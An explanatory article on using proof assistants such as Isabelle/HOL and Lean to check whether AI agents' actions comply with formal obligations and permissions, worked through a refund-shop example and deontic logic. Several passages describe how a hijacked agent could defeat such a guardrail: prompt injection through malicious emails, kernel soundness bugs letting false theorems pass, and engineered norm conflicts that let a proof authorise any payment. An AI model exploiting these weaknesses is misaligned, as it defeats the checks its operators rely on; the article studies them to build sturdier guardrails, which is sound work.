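# Can interactive theorem provers check the normative reasoning of AI agents?

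## What a proof assistant checks, and where it could stand between an agent and its actions

An interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant, is software that checks proofs step by step. People and programs write the proofs, along with definitions and mathematical statements, in a formal language. The best known proof assistants are Isabelle/HOL, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Mathematicians use them to check theorems, and engineers use them to show that a compiler or a chip meets its specification. Several research groups now propose using them to check the actions of AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as a payment system or a mailbox. An agent works under rules about what it must, may and must not do. If people write those rules in a formal language, a proof assistant can help establish whether an action complies with them, and a component outside the model,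 usually called a guardrail, can block the action if the check fails.

### Statement, proof and kernel

Take a shop whose agent handles refunds. The order must belong to the customer who asks, the customer must have confirmed this refund, and no order gets more than one refund. Logicians call such rules norms and sort them into obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The shop's agent has an obligation to get confirmation before it pays, it is under a prohibition against paying twice, and it has permission to pay once every condition holds. The notions hang together: to prohibit an act is to oblige the agent to refrain from it, and in the standard logic of obligation whatever is obligatory is also permitted. For this small shop, one line captures when a refund is permissible:

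MayRefund(c, o) ⟺ Owns(c, o) ∧ Confirmed(c, o) ∧ ¬Refunded(o)

Here c is a customer and o an order, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

Suppose Ana asks for her money back on order 17. The shop's records show that she owns the order, that she confirmed the refund, and that nobody has refunded it before. To prove MayRefund(Ana, 17), we join these three facts with "and", then apply the rule from right to left. The checker checks only whether each step has the form of an accepted rule of logic. If Ana's confirmation concerned order 71, the joined facts would not fit the right-hand side of the rule, and the checker would reject the proof at that point, even if a convincing explanation came with it.

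The kernel does this checking. It is a small program that developers deliberately keep separate from the rest of the proof assistant. People rarely write proofs at the kernel's level of detail. Instead they write tactics, which are commands such as "split this into cases" or "simplify the arithmetic". Each tactic is a program that produces a piece of the detailed proof. According to the Lean language reference, this separation matters because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a bug in a tactic can waste a user's time but cannot make Lean accept a false statement as a theorem.

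The proof about Ana took two steps, and anyone could find it. In general, though, the search for a proof has no fixed bound. At each step, thousands of earlier results may apply, there may be infinitely many objects to apply them to, and most choices don't lead to a proof. Checking a finished proof means reading through it once, which Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, compare to checking a solved puzzle. The work of checking still depends on the proof's length, which can vary enormously with the choice of logic. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, retell the logician George Boolos's example of a small argument from five axioms. Its shortest proof in the kind of first-order system that most automated provers are based on has more steps than anyone could write down in this universe. Once a person adds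 a single definition in higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties as well as objects, automated provers complete the proof in milliseconds.

### Automation, and two neighbouring tools

Machines can do much of the search for a proof. In Isabelle/HOL, the command Sledgehammer sends the current goal to several external automated provers and returns a proof if one of them succeeds. Another command, Nitpick, looks for a countermodel, which is a concrete situation where all the assumptions hold but the conclusion fails. Suppose the shop's lawyer had written "one refund per request" and somebody tried to prove that no order is ever refunded twice. Nitpick could return a countermodel with one order and two requests, which is more useful than a proof attempt that runs on without result. Failing to find a countermodel doesn't prove the conclusion, since Nitpick tries only situations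 of limited size. In Lean, a tactic called grind handles much of the routine work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses it for arithmetic, for reasoning about equalities and for trying out known lemmas on the case at hand.

SMT solvers and model checkers do related work. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula about numbers, equalities and the like and tries to determine, without human help, whether anything could make it true. It is fast within its range, but it may answer "unknown", and a user who accepts its answer without a proof is trusting a large, complicated program. A model checker takes a description of a system as states and transitions and explores what the system can reach. For the shop, it might find a run in which the agent pays, loses the connection, retries and pays again. Proof assistants accept far richer statements than either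 tool, but a person or program has to come up with the proof. In practice, the tools are often combined. For example, Sledgehammer calls SMT solvers among other provers, and Isabelle then rebuilds the proof for its own kernel, so the user has to trust the kernel but not the solver.

### How language models do on their own

The model could instead judge its own compliance. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle the logic this would require. They filled templates for inferences about obligation and permission with sensible content, content contrary to common sense, or nonsense words. One task had 640 single-premise problems, such as whether "you are permitted not to attend" follows from "you are not required to attend", and another had 480 problems with two premises. For comparison, they built matching sets about knowledge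 and certainty. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4.

GPT-4o did best, solving 97% of the single-premise problems and 92% of the two-premise ones when the prompt included one worked example per pattern, and 84% and 78% without examples. On single-premise problems without worked examples, it scored 94% when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they went against it, although the logic was the same. Negation also caused errors. A typical mistake is to reason that if the goods are faulty, the shop must give a refund, and since the goods are not faulty, the shop need not give one. The conclusion does not follow, because the shop may owe the refund for another reason.

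Some of the other errors seem less damning. GPT-4o often rejected the step from obligation to permission, getting 57% of those cases right without examples, but it accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" every time. Ozeki and colleagues trace part of this inconsistency to one of the phrasings for permission, "you can choose to". In ordinary English, we wouldn't say that someone who must follow the rules of a game can choose to follow them, so there was some reason to reject the step. Steps that add an alternative to a duty, such as from "the shop must refund Ana" to "the shop must refund Ana or insult her", raise a similar doubt. They are valid in standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, but the benchmark marks them as invalid, following intuition. A model's score here depends on which logic the examiner prefers. A formal checker would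 also depend on that choice, though somebody would have to make it openly.

Those models date from 2024, and researchers have since moved from one-line inferences to whole rulebooks. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law. The best model scored 44.4% on the benchmark's hard subset of tax calculations. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models search the statute as a file and run code. GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax calculations, while the small open model Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. The researchers ran the GPT models with extended reasoning switched off, so the GPT scores probably understate what those models can do.

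The most recent measurement is *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 11 models folders of documents and 240 problems in six fields, from procurement to database administration. It scored each answer by multiplying its correctness by a grade for the reasoning behind it. GPT-6.1 Sol came first with 55.3 out of 100, and its score rose only to 60.4 when it was given the correct rules in advance. The average across all models fell from 76.5 on problems with at most three rules to 23.6 on problems with fourteen or more. The test included neither GPT-6 Astra, which built the scenarios, nor any Claude model, so it does not establish the best score a model could reach in 2026. It also covers rules in general, including tax formulas and game mechanics, so only part of it concerns obligation and permission.

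The shop has three rules, and a strong model in late 2026 would seldom get them wrong. A guardrail has a second justification that does not depend on average accuracy. An agent reads text that strangers wrote, and as Ciliberto and colleagues stress, a malicious email or web page can redirect it. If the same model judges the refund, whatever misled the agent may also mislead the judge. Persuasive text does not affect a kernel's check of a proof. A kernel can catch a wrongly applied rule, but it cannot detect that a relevant rule was left out. RuleTrek hints at how many failures would remain. Yuan and colleagues sorted GPT-6.1 Sol's failures by the first decisive mistake, and in 54.9% of them the model had the relevant evidence but picked the wrong rules.

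### Three places for the check

Proposals differ in when the proving happens. It can happen before anything runs, while people are still writing the rules. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, describe LogiKEy, a method for trying out norms, and the logics in which to write them, inside Isabelle/HOL. The shop could prove that its rules never permit two refunds on one order, or ask Nitpick for a case where the agent has both a duty to pay and a duty not to. Such a result covers every customer and every order, which no list of test cases does. It remains a result about the rules. Whether the running agent respects them depends on whatever enforces them, and here the proof has nothing to say about that. (LogiKEy's designers also have run time in mind: their architecture includes an ethical reasoner that assesses critical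 actions before execution.)

A verified decision procedure closes part of that gap. An ordinary program answers "allow" or "deny" for each proposed refund, and its developers have already proved that its answers agree with the formal rules on every possible input. Sankar and colleagues built LeanGuard this way. Ana doesn't have to wait for a proof, because the proofs were finished when the shop installed its policy. However, the program must be able to settle every rule by computation. The shop still has to trust the formal version of its rules and the software that looks up who owns order 17. It must also make sure the agent has no other route to the payment system and the compiled program behaves like the verified one.

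The remaining option is to require a separate proof for each action, which is then called a proof-carrying action. In Ciliberto and colleagues' system, the agent sends a proof with every request, and the request goes through only if the kernel accepts the proof. Since the guardrail no longer has to work out the answer itself, a rule can be any precise statement, including one that no program could decide in general. The agent has to do the hard work of searching for a proof, and if it doesn't find one, even a proper refund is blocked. The trusted side has to generate the statement to be proved, because an agent free to choose its own could request a refund with a proof of something irrelevant, such as that 17 is odd. The guarantee then depends on the kernel, that statement, and the description of what each tool does to the world.

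The kernel deserves more suspicion here than in the other two arrangements. When a shop's own engineers write the proofs, the kernel guards against honest mistakes, but an agent that writes them may be hijacked or working against the shop. The Lean developers name "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases for which they recommend a stricter procedure: build the proof in a sandbox, export it, replay it with Lean's kernel or an independent checker, and confirm that it proves the intended statement. Two episodes in July 2026 show that the risk is practical. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug, found by Patrick Hulin with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, though the stricter procedure would have stopped it. Six days later the Lean (2026) team fixed a bug that got through the stricter procedure as well. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel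 soundness bug #14576* reports that Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, had used it in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the flaw. Kumar showed, however, that one proof could exploit the kernel's bug and a separate bug in nanoda together, so a second checker makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

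### What follows from the norms, and whether the norms are right

Kernel bugs are rare, and developers fix them quickly. The team had a repair for the second one an hour after the report. Wrong norms or facts are a more ordinary cause of failure, because a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the norms and facts as stated. If a database error assigns order 17 to Ben, there is a valid proof that Ben may have Ana's money. If the lawyer's "one refund per request" goes into the system unnoticed, every second payment will also come with a valid proof. The Lean developers likewise say that their strictest check is meaningful only if the trusted statement of the theorem is correct, and Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement cannot repair a contract "that says the wrong thing".

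Contradictory norms are worse than mistaken ones, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent may refund any parcel the carrier reports lost, but forgets to make an exception to the confirmation rule. If the carrier reports Ana's parcel lost before she has confirmed anything, the rules both permit and forbid the refund. A proof assistant will then accept proofs that the agent may refund Ana, that it may not, and that it may refund every order in the shop, and its kernel will have checked each one correctly.

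## Writing duties, knowledge and time in higher-order logic

The shop's rule treats MayRefund as an ordinary predicate, and the prover has no other information about permission. If the lawyer adds a second predicate, MustRefund, the prover can't derive "may refund" from "must refund" until someone adds an axiom linking them. Prohibitions and duties that follow from other duties will need more axioms. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) call this the logic-external approach in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*. The alternative is to build the links into the meaning of "ought". Users can do this with a few definitions in higher-order logic (HOL), the language of Isabelle/HOL, through a technique called shallow embedding.

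### An "ought" made of possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could be. In one world the agent refunds Ana, in another it refuses, in a third she never ordered anything. Since a sentence can be true at one world and false at another, we can represent it as a function that takes a world and returns true or false. Confirmed(Ana, 17) then returns true at exactly the worlds where Ana has confirmed the refund on order 17. The notation λw. … means "the function that takes w and returns …", and the connectives of the new logic are functions of this kind:

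¬φ = λw. ¬(φ w)

φ ∧ ψ = λw. φ w ∧ ψ w

φ → ψ = λw. φ w → ψ w

The symbols on the left belong to the logic we are building, and those on the right are HOL's own. Obligation needs one more ingredient, a relation R between worlds. We read R w v as "v is ideal from the standpoint of w", meaning that everything that ought to be so at w is so at v. Then "it ought to be that φ" says that φ holds in every ideal world:

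Oφ = λw. ∀v. R w v → φ v

An act is forbidden if the agent ought not to do it (O¬φ), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O¬φ, or Pφ for short), meaning that the act happens in at least one ideal world. R only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* point out that it does not rank them. A formula is valid if it is true at every world.

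The definitions so far allow a world to have no ideal worlds. At such a world, "φ holds in every ideal world" is true for any φ, so everything is obligatory and nothing is permitted. To rule this out, we require every world to have at least one ideal world, ∀w. ∃v. R w v, a condition called seriality. Oφ → Pφ is then a theorem, because if φ holds in every ideal world, it holds in at least one. The result is standard deontic logic, also known as KD.

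The definition also commits us to two other principles that we may not want. First, whatever is logically valid is obligatory, because it holds in all worlds and so in the ideal ones. Second, if ψ follows from φ, then Oψ follows from Oφ. The second principle allows the odd step from "the shop must refund Ana" to "the shop must refund Ana or insult her", since the shop does one or the other in any world where it refunds her.

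### One refund norm and what follows from it

Quantifiers take one more definition: ∀x. φ x becomes λw. ∀x. φ x w. With that we can write the shop's confirmation rule for all customers c and orders o:

∀c. ∀o. ¬Confirmed(c, o) → O¬Pay(c, o)

Suppose the rule is true at every world. We want to prove that if Ana has not confirmed the refund on order 17, the agent has no duty to pay it. Let w be any world where she has not confirmed. By the rule, the agent does not pay in any world that is ideal from w. Seriality guarantees that at least one world, v, is ideal from w. The agent does not pay at v, so it is false that it pays in every world ideal from w, and therefore ¬O Pay(Ana, 17) holds at w. Without seriality, we could not infer that v exists, and the countermodel finder Nitpick could find a countermodel with a single world from which no world is ideal.

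An Isabelle user writes the norm with O, and the system unfolds it into a statement about worlds. After unfolding, every question is an ordinary HOL question that Sledgehammer and Nitpick already handle, so nobody has to write a new theorem prover for the logic of obligation.

The English rule "no payment without confirmation" has another natural translation, O(Pay(c, o) → Confirmed(c, o)), which puts the condition inside the obligation and behaves quite differently. Suppose Ana has not confirmed, but in the only ideal world she has confirmed and the agent pays her. This version is true, since the payment comes with a confirmation in the ideal world. But O Pay(Ana, 17) is also true, so the agent ought to pay Ana now, without her confirmation. A guardrail that blocks whatever the rules forbid would allow the payment.

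All the norms so far are prohibitions, and we can't prove from prohibitions alone that anything is permitted. To prove P Pay(Ana, 17), we would have to show that some ideal world contains the payment, and the rules don't imply that one does. The shop must either add an explicit permission for refunds that meet all three conditions or have the guardrail treat anything that isn't prohibited as permitted. Under the second policy, the guardrail would also permit any action the shop forgot to prohibit.

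### Knowledge and time

Knowledge works the same way with a different relation. Let E w v mean that, for all the agent knows at w, it might be in v. Then

Kφ = λw. ∀v. E w v → φ v

and the agent knows φ if φ holds in every world it cannot rule out. If the actual world is always among these, we get Kφ → φ, so that only truths can be known. With several agents, each has its own relation. The shop can now tighten its rule to ¬K Confirmed(c, o) → O¬Pay(c, o), which forbids payment unless the agent knows of the confirmation. If Ana confirmed by telephone and nobody recorded it, the old rule would not stand in the way of the refund but the new one would. The new rule also implies the old one, because an agent cannot know of a confirmation that never happened.

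For time, let w < v mean that v is a later moment than w, and define Gφ ("from now on, always φ") as λw. ∀v. w < v → φ v. The ban on second refunds then has two possible forms. Refunded(o) → G O¬Pay(c, o) means that at every later moment the agent will have a duty not to pay. Refunded(o) → O G¬Pay(c, o) means that the agent now has a duty never to pay again. The two sound alike in English, but neither implies the other, because nothing yet connects R with the order of time. Only the first form lets a guardrail that runs tomorrow derive that a payment is forbidden tomorrow. Anyone combining the logics has to decide how duties carry over from one moment to the next and add that as a condition on R and <.

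*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) presents a richer logic that combines obligation, knowledge, action and branching time. It is designed to excuse agents who fail through ignorance, such as a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but does not know how. An agent's obligations at each moment come from comparing the actions available to it. Roughly, one action dominates another if it does at least as well however things turn out. In the shop example, such a logic could distinguish an agent that pays Ben because the database wrongly lists him as the owner of order 17 from one that pays him knowing that he is not the owner.

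Logics of this kind can limit what the automated tools are able to check. Benzmüller and colleagues report on a master's thesis by Paul Meder, who embedded a temporal logic of agency called T-STIT in Isabelle/HOL. The countermodel finder, Nitpick, gave no useful answers because it searches only for finite models, and T-STIT has only infinite ones, since its axioms require time to go on without end. Users of such a logic can still prove theorems, but they lose the quickest way to discover that a rule is wrong.

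### The guard who ought to know

Each of these operators is reasonable on its own. Together they can prove things nobody wants, and the best-known example comes from Lennart Åqvist in 1967. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* sets out, somebody is robbing a bank, and Jones, the guard, ought to know it. Write r for "the bank is being robbed". The derivation takes four lines:

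1. O K r (Jones ought to know that the bank is being robbed)
2. K r → r (only truths can be known)
3. O K r → O r (from line 2, since duties carry over to whatever follows from them)
4. O r (from lines 1 and 3)

Jones knows of the robbery in every ideal world, and he can know of it only if it is happening, so there is a robbery in every ideal world. This means that the bank ought to be robbed. Li (2023), in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, adds the obvious premise that the bank ought not to be robbed. We now have both O r and O¬r, which seriality makes contradictory, so any formula can be derived.

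The shop could run into this problem with two sensible rules, that people ought not to defraud it and that if somebody does, the agent ought to know. Before deployment, Nitpick would correctly report that the rules are consistent, because they are as long as no fraud occurs. When the first fraud occurs, the facts and the rules together become contradictory, as they did with the lost parcel. A consistency check will catch this only if it is also run with the assumption that a fraud is taking place.

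Li also examines a possible part of the solution, the principle that we have no duty to know what is false (OKφ → φ). Applied to Kφ, the principle gives O K Kφ → Kφ. In a standard logic of knowledge where whoever knows something also knows that they know it, K Kφ is equivalent to Kφ, so we get O Kφ → Kφ, which means that everyone knows whatever they ought to know. A shop with the rule "if the customer has confirmed, the agent ought to know it" could then prove from a customer's confirmation that the agent knows of it, even if nobody had looked at the records, and the tightened payment rule would no longer block any payments.

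Li's repair splits knowledge into belief and truth, and checks the two parts in different worlds. "Jones ought to know that r" then means that r is true in the actual world and that Jones believes r in the ideal worlds. This blocks both unwanted results and keeps the principle about falsehoods. To embed it, we would make a proposition a function of two worlds instead of one. However, in Li's model of the bank case, the ideal world contains no robbery, but Jones believes there that one is going on. It is hard to see why a world where the guard has this false belief should count as ideal.

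### Proving that an embedding is faithful

The shop's guarantee now depends on the definition of O as well as on the rules. If the definition's author had typed R v w instead of R w v, O would describe the worlds from whose standpoint this one is ideal. Isabelle would accept the definition, and the kernel would check each proof correctly, but the proofs would no longer be about obligation as the textbook defines it.

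The safeguard is a proof of faithfulness. An embedding is faithful if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL, so the embedding neither adds valid formulas nor loses any. Benzmüller and colleagues treat faithfulness as the main test of success for an embedded logic. In the original LogiKEy paper they rely on pen-and-paper proofs, which they note cannot rule out bugs in the actual Isabelle file.

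*Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) moves these proofs into Isabelle. This requires representing the original logic in Isabelle too, which is done with a deep embedding. In a deep embedding, a formula is a data structure, a tree built from atoms, negations, implications and boxes (the box is the general form of O, with no condition on R). A separate recursive definition specifies when a tree is true at a world. It follows the textbook almost symbol for symbol, so a reader can compare the two by eye. A shallow embedding represents only a formula's meaning, as a function from worlds to truth values. "Ana owns the order and has confirmed" and "Ana has confirmed and owns the order" are different trees but the same function. A shallow embedding therefore cannot express questions about wording, such as how many exceptions a rule contains.

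Benzmüller links the two with a translation from trees to functions and proves by induction that truth is preserved. The claim holds for atoms, and if it holds for the parts of a formula, it holds for the whole. Isabelle's automation finishes every case without help. He also compares two kinds of shallow embedding. The maximal kind passes the set of worlds, the relation R and the facts at each world along with every formula. The minimal kind, which is the one we used for the shop, fixes all of these in the background and passes along only the current world. He tried Sledgehammer on 38 true statements and Nitpick on 5 false ones, with these results:

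| Embedding | What a formula is | Proofs found (of 38) | Countermodels found (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal shallow | a function of a world | 36 | 5 |
| Maximal shallow | a function of a model and a world | 34 | 4 |
| Deep | a tree, with truth defined separately | 33 | 5 |

The differences are small, and Benzmüller calls the experiments inconclusive because most of the examples were easy. But he gives a plausible reason for the order, which is that a minimal embedding unfolds into shorter formulas and so leaves the provers less to search through. The order also suggests a sensible division of labour, in which people inspect the deep version, the provers use the shallow one, and a checked theorem connects the two.

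Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) write in *Many Logics, One Methodology* that the method has worked so far for propositional and first-order modal logic, and that higher-order modal logic is a priority for future work. By October 2026, Benzmüller and colleagues could cite a similar automated result for monadic second-order logic, which quantifies over sets of objects. Many other embedded logics still depend on pen-and-paper proofs of faithfulness.

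### LogiKEy: keeping the logic open

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre designed LogiKEy (short for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology") around these embeddings, with three layers. The bottom layer holds the logics, such as our definitions of O and K. The middle layer holds the theory of a particular field, such as the shop's refund rules or, for a larger company, data protection law. The top layer holds the application that uses the theory. Each layer builds on the one below. If the refund rules lead to an absurd result, the engineer may change the rules or the logic beneath them.

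Benzmüller and colleagues want to make logics for normative reasoning easy to exchange and compare on real cases, whereas most systems fix the logic at the start. They argue that specialists have looked for the right logic of obligation for decades without settling on one, and they expect this to continue. Exchanging one logic for another can take little work. In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, Benzmüller and Parent (2018) encoded a few data protection norms and a situation in which a company has already broken one of them. The automated provers derived a contradiction under standard deontic logic. Benzmüller and Parent then changed the line that imports the logic to load a dyadic one, in which every duty can carry a condition, and the contradiction disappeared without any change to the norms.

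In the original paper, the purpose of this work is to govern autonomous systems with an ethical reasoner that checks actions before they run and explains its verdicts. The reasoner checks only the action itself, so either a neural network or a classical program can propose it. The paper's examples are autonomous cars, social robots, and a smart home that handles its residents' personal data around the clock and has to comply with the law on that data. This top layer is mostly a plan in the paper. The case studies belong to the lower two layers. Under the instructions for the top layer, the engineer chooses a suitable governing component, loads the theory into it, and tests offline whether it answers correctly and fast enough.

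### A calculus with its own rules of proof

The deontic cognitive event calculus, developed by a group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, gives its operators meaning through inference rules instead of possible worlds. These operators carry more detail than our O and K. In *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017), B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t, and similar operators cover knowledge, desire, intention, perception, communication and common knowledge. The system builds on the event calculus, an older first-order system for describing how events change the world, which has expressions such as happens(e, t) for events and holds(f, t) for states of affairs.

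In the small fragment that Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe, obligation takes the form O(a, t, φ, ψ): at time t, agent a ought to bring about ψ if φ holds. With s for the shop's agent, we could borrow the event vocabulary and write the confirmation rule as

O(s, t, ¬holds(confirmed(c, o), t), ¬happens(action(s, pay(c, o)), t))

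Under the rule of proof for obligation, if an agent believes φ, and believes that it ought to do ψ when φ holds, then ψ becomes one of its goals. The rule describes how a dutiful agent forms its goals, and it depends entirely on the agent's beliefs. If the shop's agent wrongly believes that Ana has confirmed, the rule gives it no goal of withholding the money. A guardrail that applied the rule to the agent's beliefs would repeat this mistake, so it would have to start from the records instead.

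Under another rule, the agent still believes at one o'clock everything it believed at noon. This is harmless if the belief specifies a time ("at noon, nobody had refunded order 17"). Without the time, the agent would go on believing that nobody has refunded the order even after a colleague has done so.

Peveler and colleagues use a short derivation to show why a plain first-order predicate for "knows" is inadequate. Suppose an agent knows that a team's manager is its most responsible member. That member is Moe, but the agent doesn't know that Moe is the manager. First-order logic lets us replace equals by equals anywhere, so we can replace "the most responsible member" with "Moe" inside the knowledge claim and derive the false conclusion that the agent knows Moe is the manager. Their calculus forbids this replacement inside a belief or knowledge operator. An embedding in HOL allows it if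 "the owner of order 17" is a fixed object, so whoever writes the embedding has to make the owner depend on the possible world.

Åqvist's argument also fails in the fragment, because no rule extends an obligation to what follows from it. The fragment therefore cannot derive "there ought to be a robbery" from "the guard ought to know of the robbery". This restriction also blocks harmless inferences, such as deriving a duty to notify Ana from a duty to refund and notify her.

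To find proofs, the software by Govindarajulu and colleagues replaces every belief or obligation with a meaningless symbol and passes the result to a first-order prover. If the prover fails, the software applies the rules for belief and obligation to get more premises and tries again, until no new premises appear. The group calls this shadowing. In 2019 they left the proof that the algorithm is sound and complete to future work. Isabelle's kernel, by contrast, would reject an unsound step.

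Both our embedding and the calculus idealise knowledge by assuming that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Language models do not meet this assumption, as GPT-6.1 Sol's failures on RuleTrek showed. For a norm such as "the agent may pay only if it knows", the shop should define knowing as something the shop can observe, such as the agent having retrieved the confirmation record.

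### What the extra expressive power is worth

Probably the most ambitious use of LogiKEy's logics is David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formalisation of an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth held that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being, or contradict themselves. To say that a person has a right to something, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write that nobody ought to interfere with it, which puts a quantifier over people inside an obligation. Another premise says that freedom and well-being are necessary for any purpose, and so quantifies over purposes. The argument also depends on who is speaking, so they added a logic of words like "I" and "now". Isabelle verified the whole derivation, and the provers helped them find and repair some minor flaws in Gewirth's reasoning. Benzmüller and colleagues doubt that anyone could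 formalise the argument in propositional logic without trivialising it, and they seem to be right.

Norms for agents can need some of the same machinery. For example, the rule "The agent must not let a customer believe that a colleague has approved the refund when nobody has" concerns one person's belief about what another has done. Govindarajulu and colleagues, whose main example is the doctrine of double effect, list what they consider the minimum for modelling ethical principles: several kinds of attitude in one logic, attitudes tied to times, beliefs that agents have about themselves as themselves, and quantifiers. Their own fragment lacks the beliefs about oneself. But the shop's original MayRefund rule needs no operator for obligation, and neither do many rules that only specify which actions to allow.

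Farjami and colleagues tested GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model with Isabelle on 103 problems, 47 of them typical of bioethics. They ran every problem in first-order logic, standard deontic logic and two dyadic logics. In one problem, a patient confused by high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life, and the model has to justify the conclusion that the doctor ought to give it. For each problem, the model translated a premise, an explanation and a conclusion into logic, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and could revise its explanation up to three times.

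GPT-4o with standard deontic logic did best, reaching a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). First-order logic led to the fewest successes overall, although it did best on common-sense problems and the models made fewer syntax errors in it. The dyadic logics can express more than the standard one, but the models wrote malformed formulas in them more often. So adding an "ought" operator helped, but more expressive power did not help on balance. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, given the age of the models. To count as a success, Isabelle also only had to accept a proof from an explanation the model could rewrite, which is a weaker achievement than translating a fixed rule correctly.

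Because the choice of logic is open, the person who approves the rules has more to check. The shop's lawyer can read "no payment without confirmation" and say whether it is right. When she approves the formal version, she also approves decisions that the English rule doesn't show: where the condition stands in relation to O, whether an ideal world always exists, how duties persist through time, and whether "the owner" can differ from world to world. Each of these decisions changes what the guardrail allows.

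Libraries bring in further decisions that nobody at the shop made. For example, Benzmüller and colleagues note in their 2026 defence of many logics that some systems define division by zero as zero because it simplifies proofs. Suppose the shop refuses refunds to anyone whose past refunds, divided by completed orders, exceed one fifth. Under this convention, a customer with no completed orders scores zero and passes, however many refunds they have had. Benzmüller and colleagues want such conventions to be visible and open to revision, but concede that a single well-understood foundation may be the better engineering choice in industrial verification.

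That concession suits the shop fairly well, because its engineers can compare several logics while they draft the rules, then settle on one and keep it fixed while the agent is running. The lawyer can take part without reading λ-terms. In LogiKEy's procedure, users explore what a theory implies and compare the results with their expectations. She can judge those results in plain language, considering whether the agent may pay Ana before she confirms, whether it may pay her twice, and what it ought to do once a fraud is under way.

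## When duties conflict or have already been breached

When a fraud is under way or a refund has gone out without confirmation, somebody has already breached a duty, and the shop needs rules for what to do next. Standard deontic logic is poorly suited to such situations, which is also a security problem for a guardrail that accepts proofs.

### How one conflict can license any action

In the bank robbery example, O r and O¬r contradicted each other because of seriality, and any formula followed. Giving up seriality removes the contradiction, but conflicting duties still make everything obligatory. Duties still combine, so an agent with the duties Op and O¬p ought to do p ∧ ¬p, from which everything follows. Logicians call this deontic explosion. A guardrail that allows whatever the agent provably ought to do would then allow anything.

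The contradiction over Ana's lost parcel came from an oversight, but an attacker who knows that the rules clash over lost parcels could cause one on purpose with just an unconfirmed order and a false loss report. If the guardrail loads the facts about all orders into every check, a hijacked agent can then prove that it may pay any sum to anyone. Loading only the facts about the order in question limits the damage to requests about that order, but the agent could still prove that it may send the money to a stranger.

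### Chisholm's paradox in a data-protection case

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies because somebody has breached another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm used an example to show that standard deontic logic mishandles such obligations. In it, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, but he doesn't go. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and he ought not to tell them if he doesn't.

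In the original LogiKEy paper, Benzmüller and colleagues found the same pattern in data protection. Their first and third norms come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the second could come from a company's agreement with its customer. Let the data be Ana's address, and write L for "the shop processes it lawfully" and E for "the shop erases it":

1. O L (the shop ought to process the address lawfully)
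2. O(L → ¬E) (it ought to be that the shop keeps the address if it processes it lawfully)
3. ¬L → O E (if the shop processed it unlawfully, it ought to erase it)
4. ¬L (the shop processed it without Ana's consent)
5. O¬E (from 1 and 2, since the shop processes the address lawfully in every ideal world, and so keeps it)
6. O E (from 3 and 4)
7. ¬O E (from 5, by seriality)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, although the first four sentences seem fine in English. When Benzmüller and colleagues entered their version in Isabelle, an automated prover derived the contradiction within a few milliseconds. The provers also derived that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought to keep the data, and that somebody ought to kill Mary, who has no other role in the case.

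We could try moving the "ought" in sentences 2 and 3. Each can govern the whole conditional or only its second half, which gives four versions. Benzmüller and colleagues use Isabelle encodings of the four versions of Chisholm's story in their logic course, because each fails:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(L → ¬E) | ¬L → O E | The four sentences are contradictory. |
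| O(L → ¬E) | O(¬L → E) | Sentence 3 already follows from sentence 1, and the shop ought to keep the address. |
| L → O¬E | ¬L → O E | Sentence 2 already follows from sentence 4. |
| L → O¬E | O(¬L → E) | Both conditional sentences are redundant, and no duty to erase follows. |

The third version is consistent and yields the duty to erase, but it fails when the remedy presupposes the breach. Suppose that, if the shop processed Ana's address unlawfully, it ought to admit this to her. It can admit this only if it happened, and whatever follows from something that ought to be so ought to be so too. The shop therefore ought to have processed the address unlawfully, which contradicts sentence 1. The same problem arises in the example of the guard who ought to know about the robbery. Farjami (2020), in *Discursive Input/Output Logic*, lists another classic example, in which Smith ought not to kill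 Jones but, if he does, ought to kill him gently.

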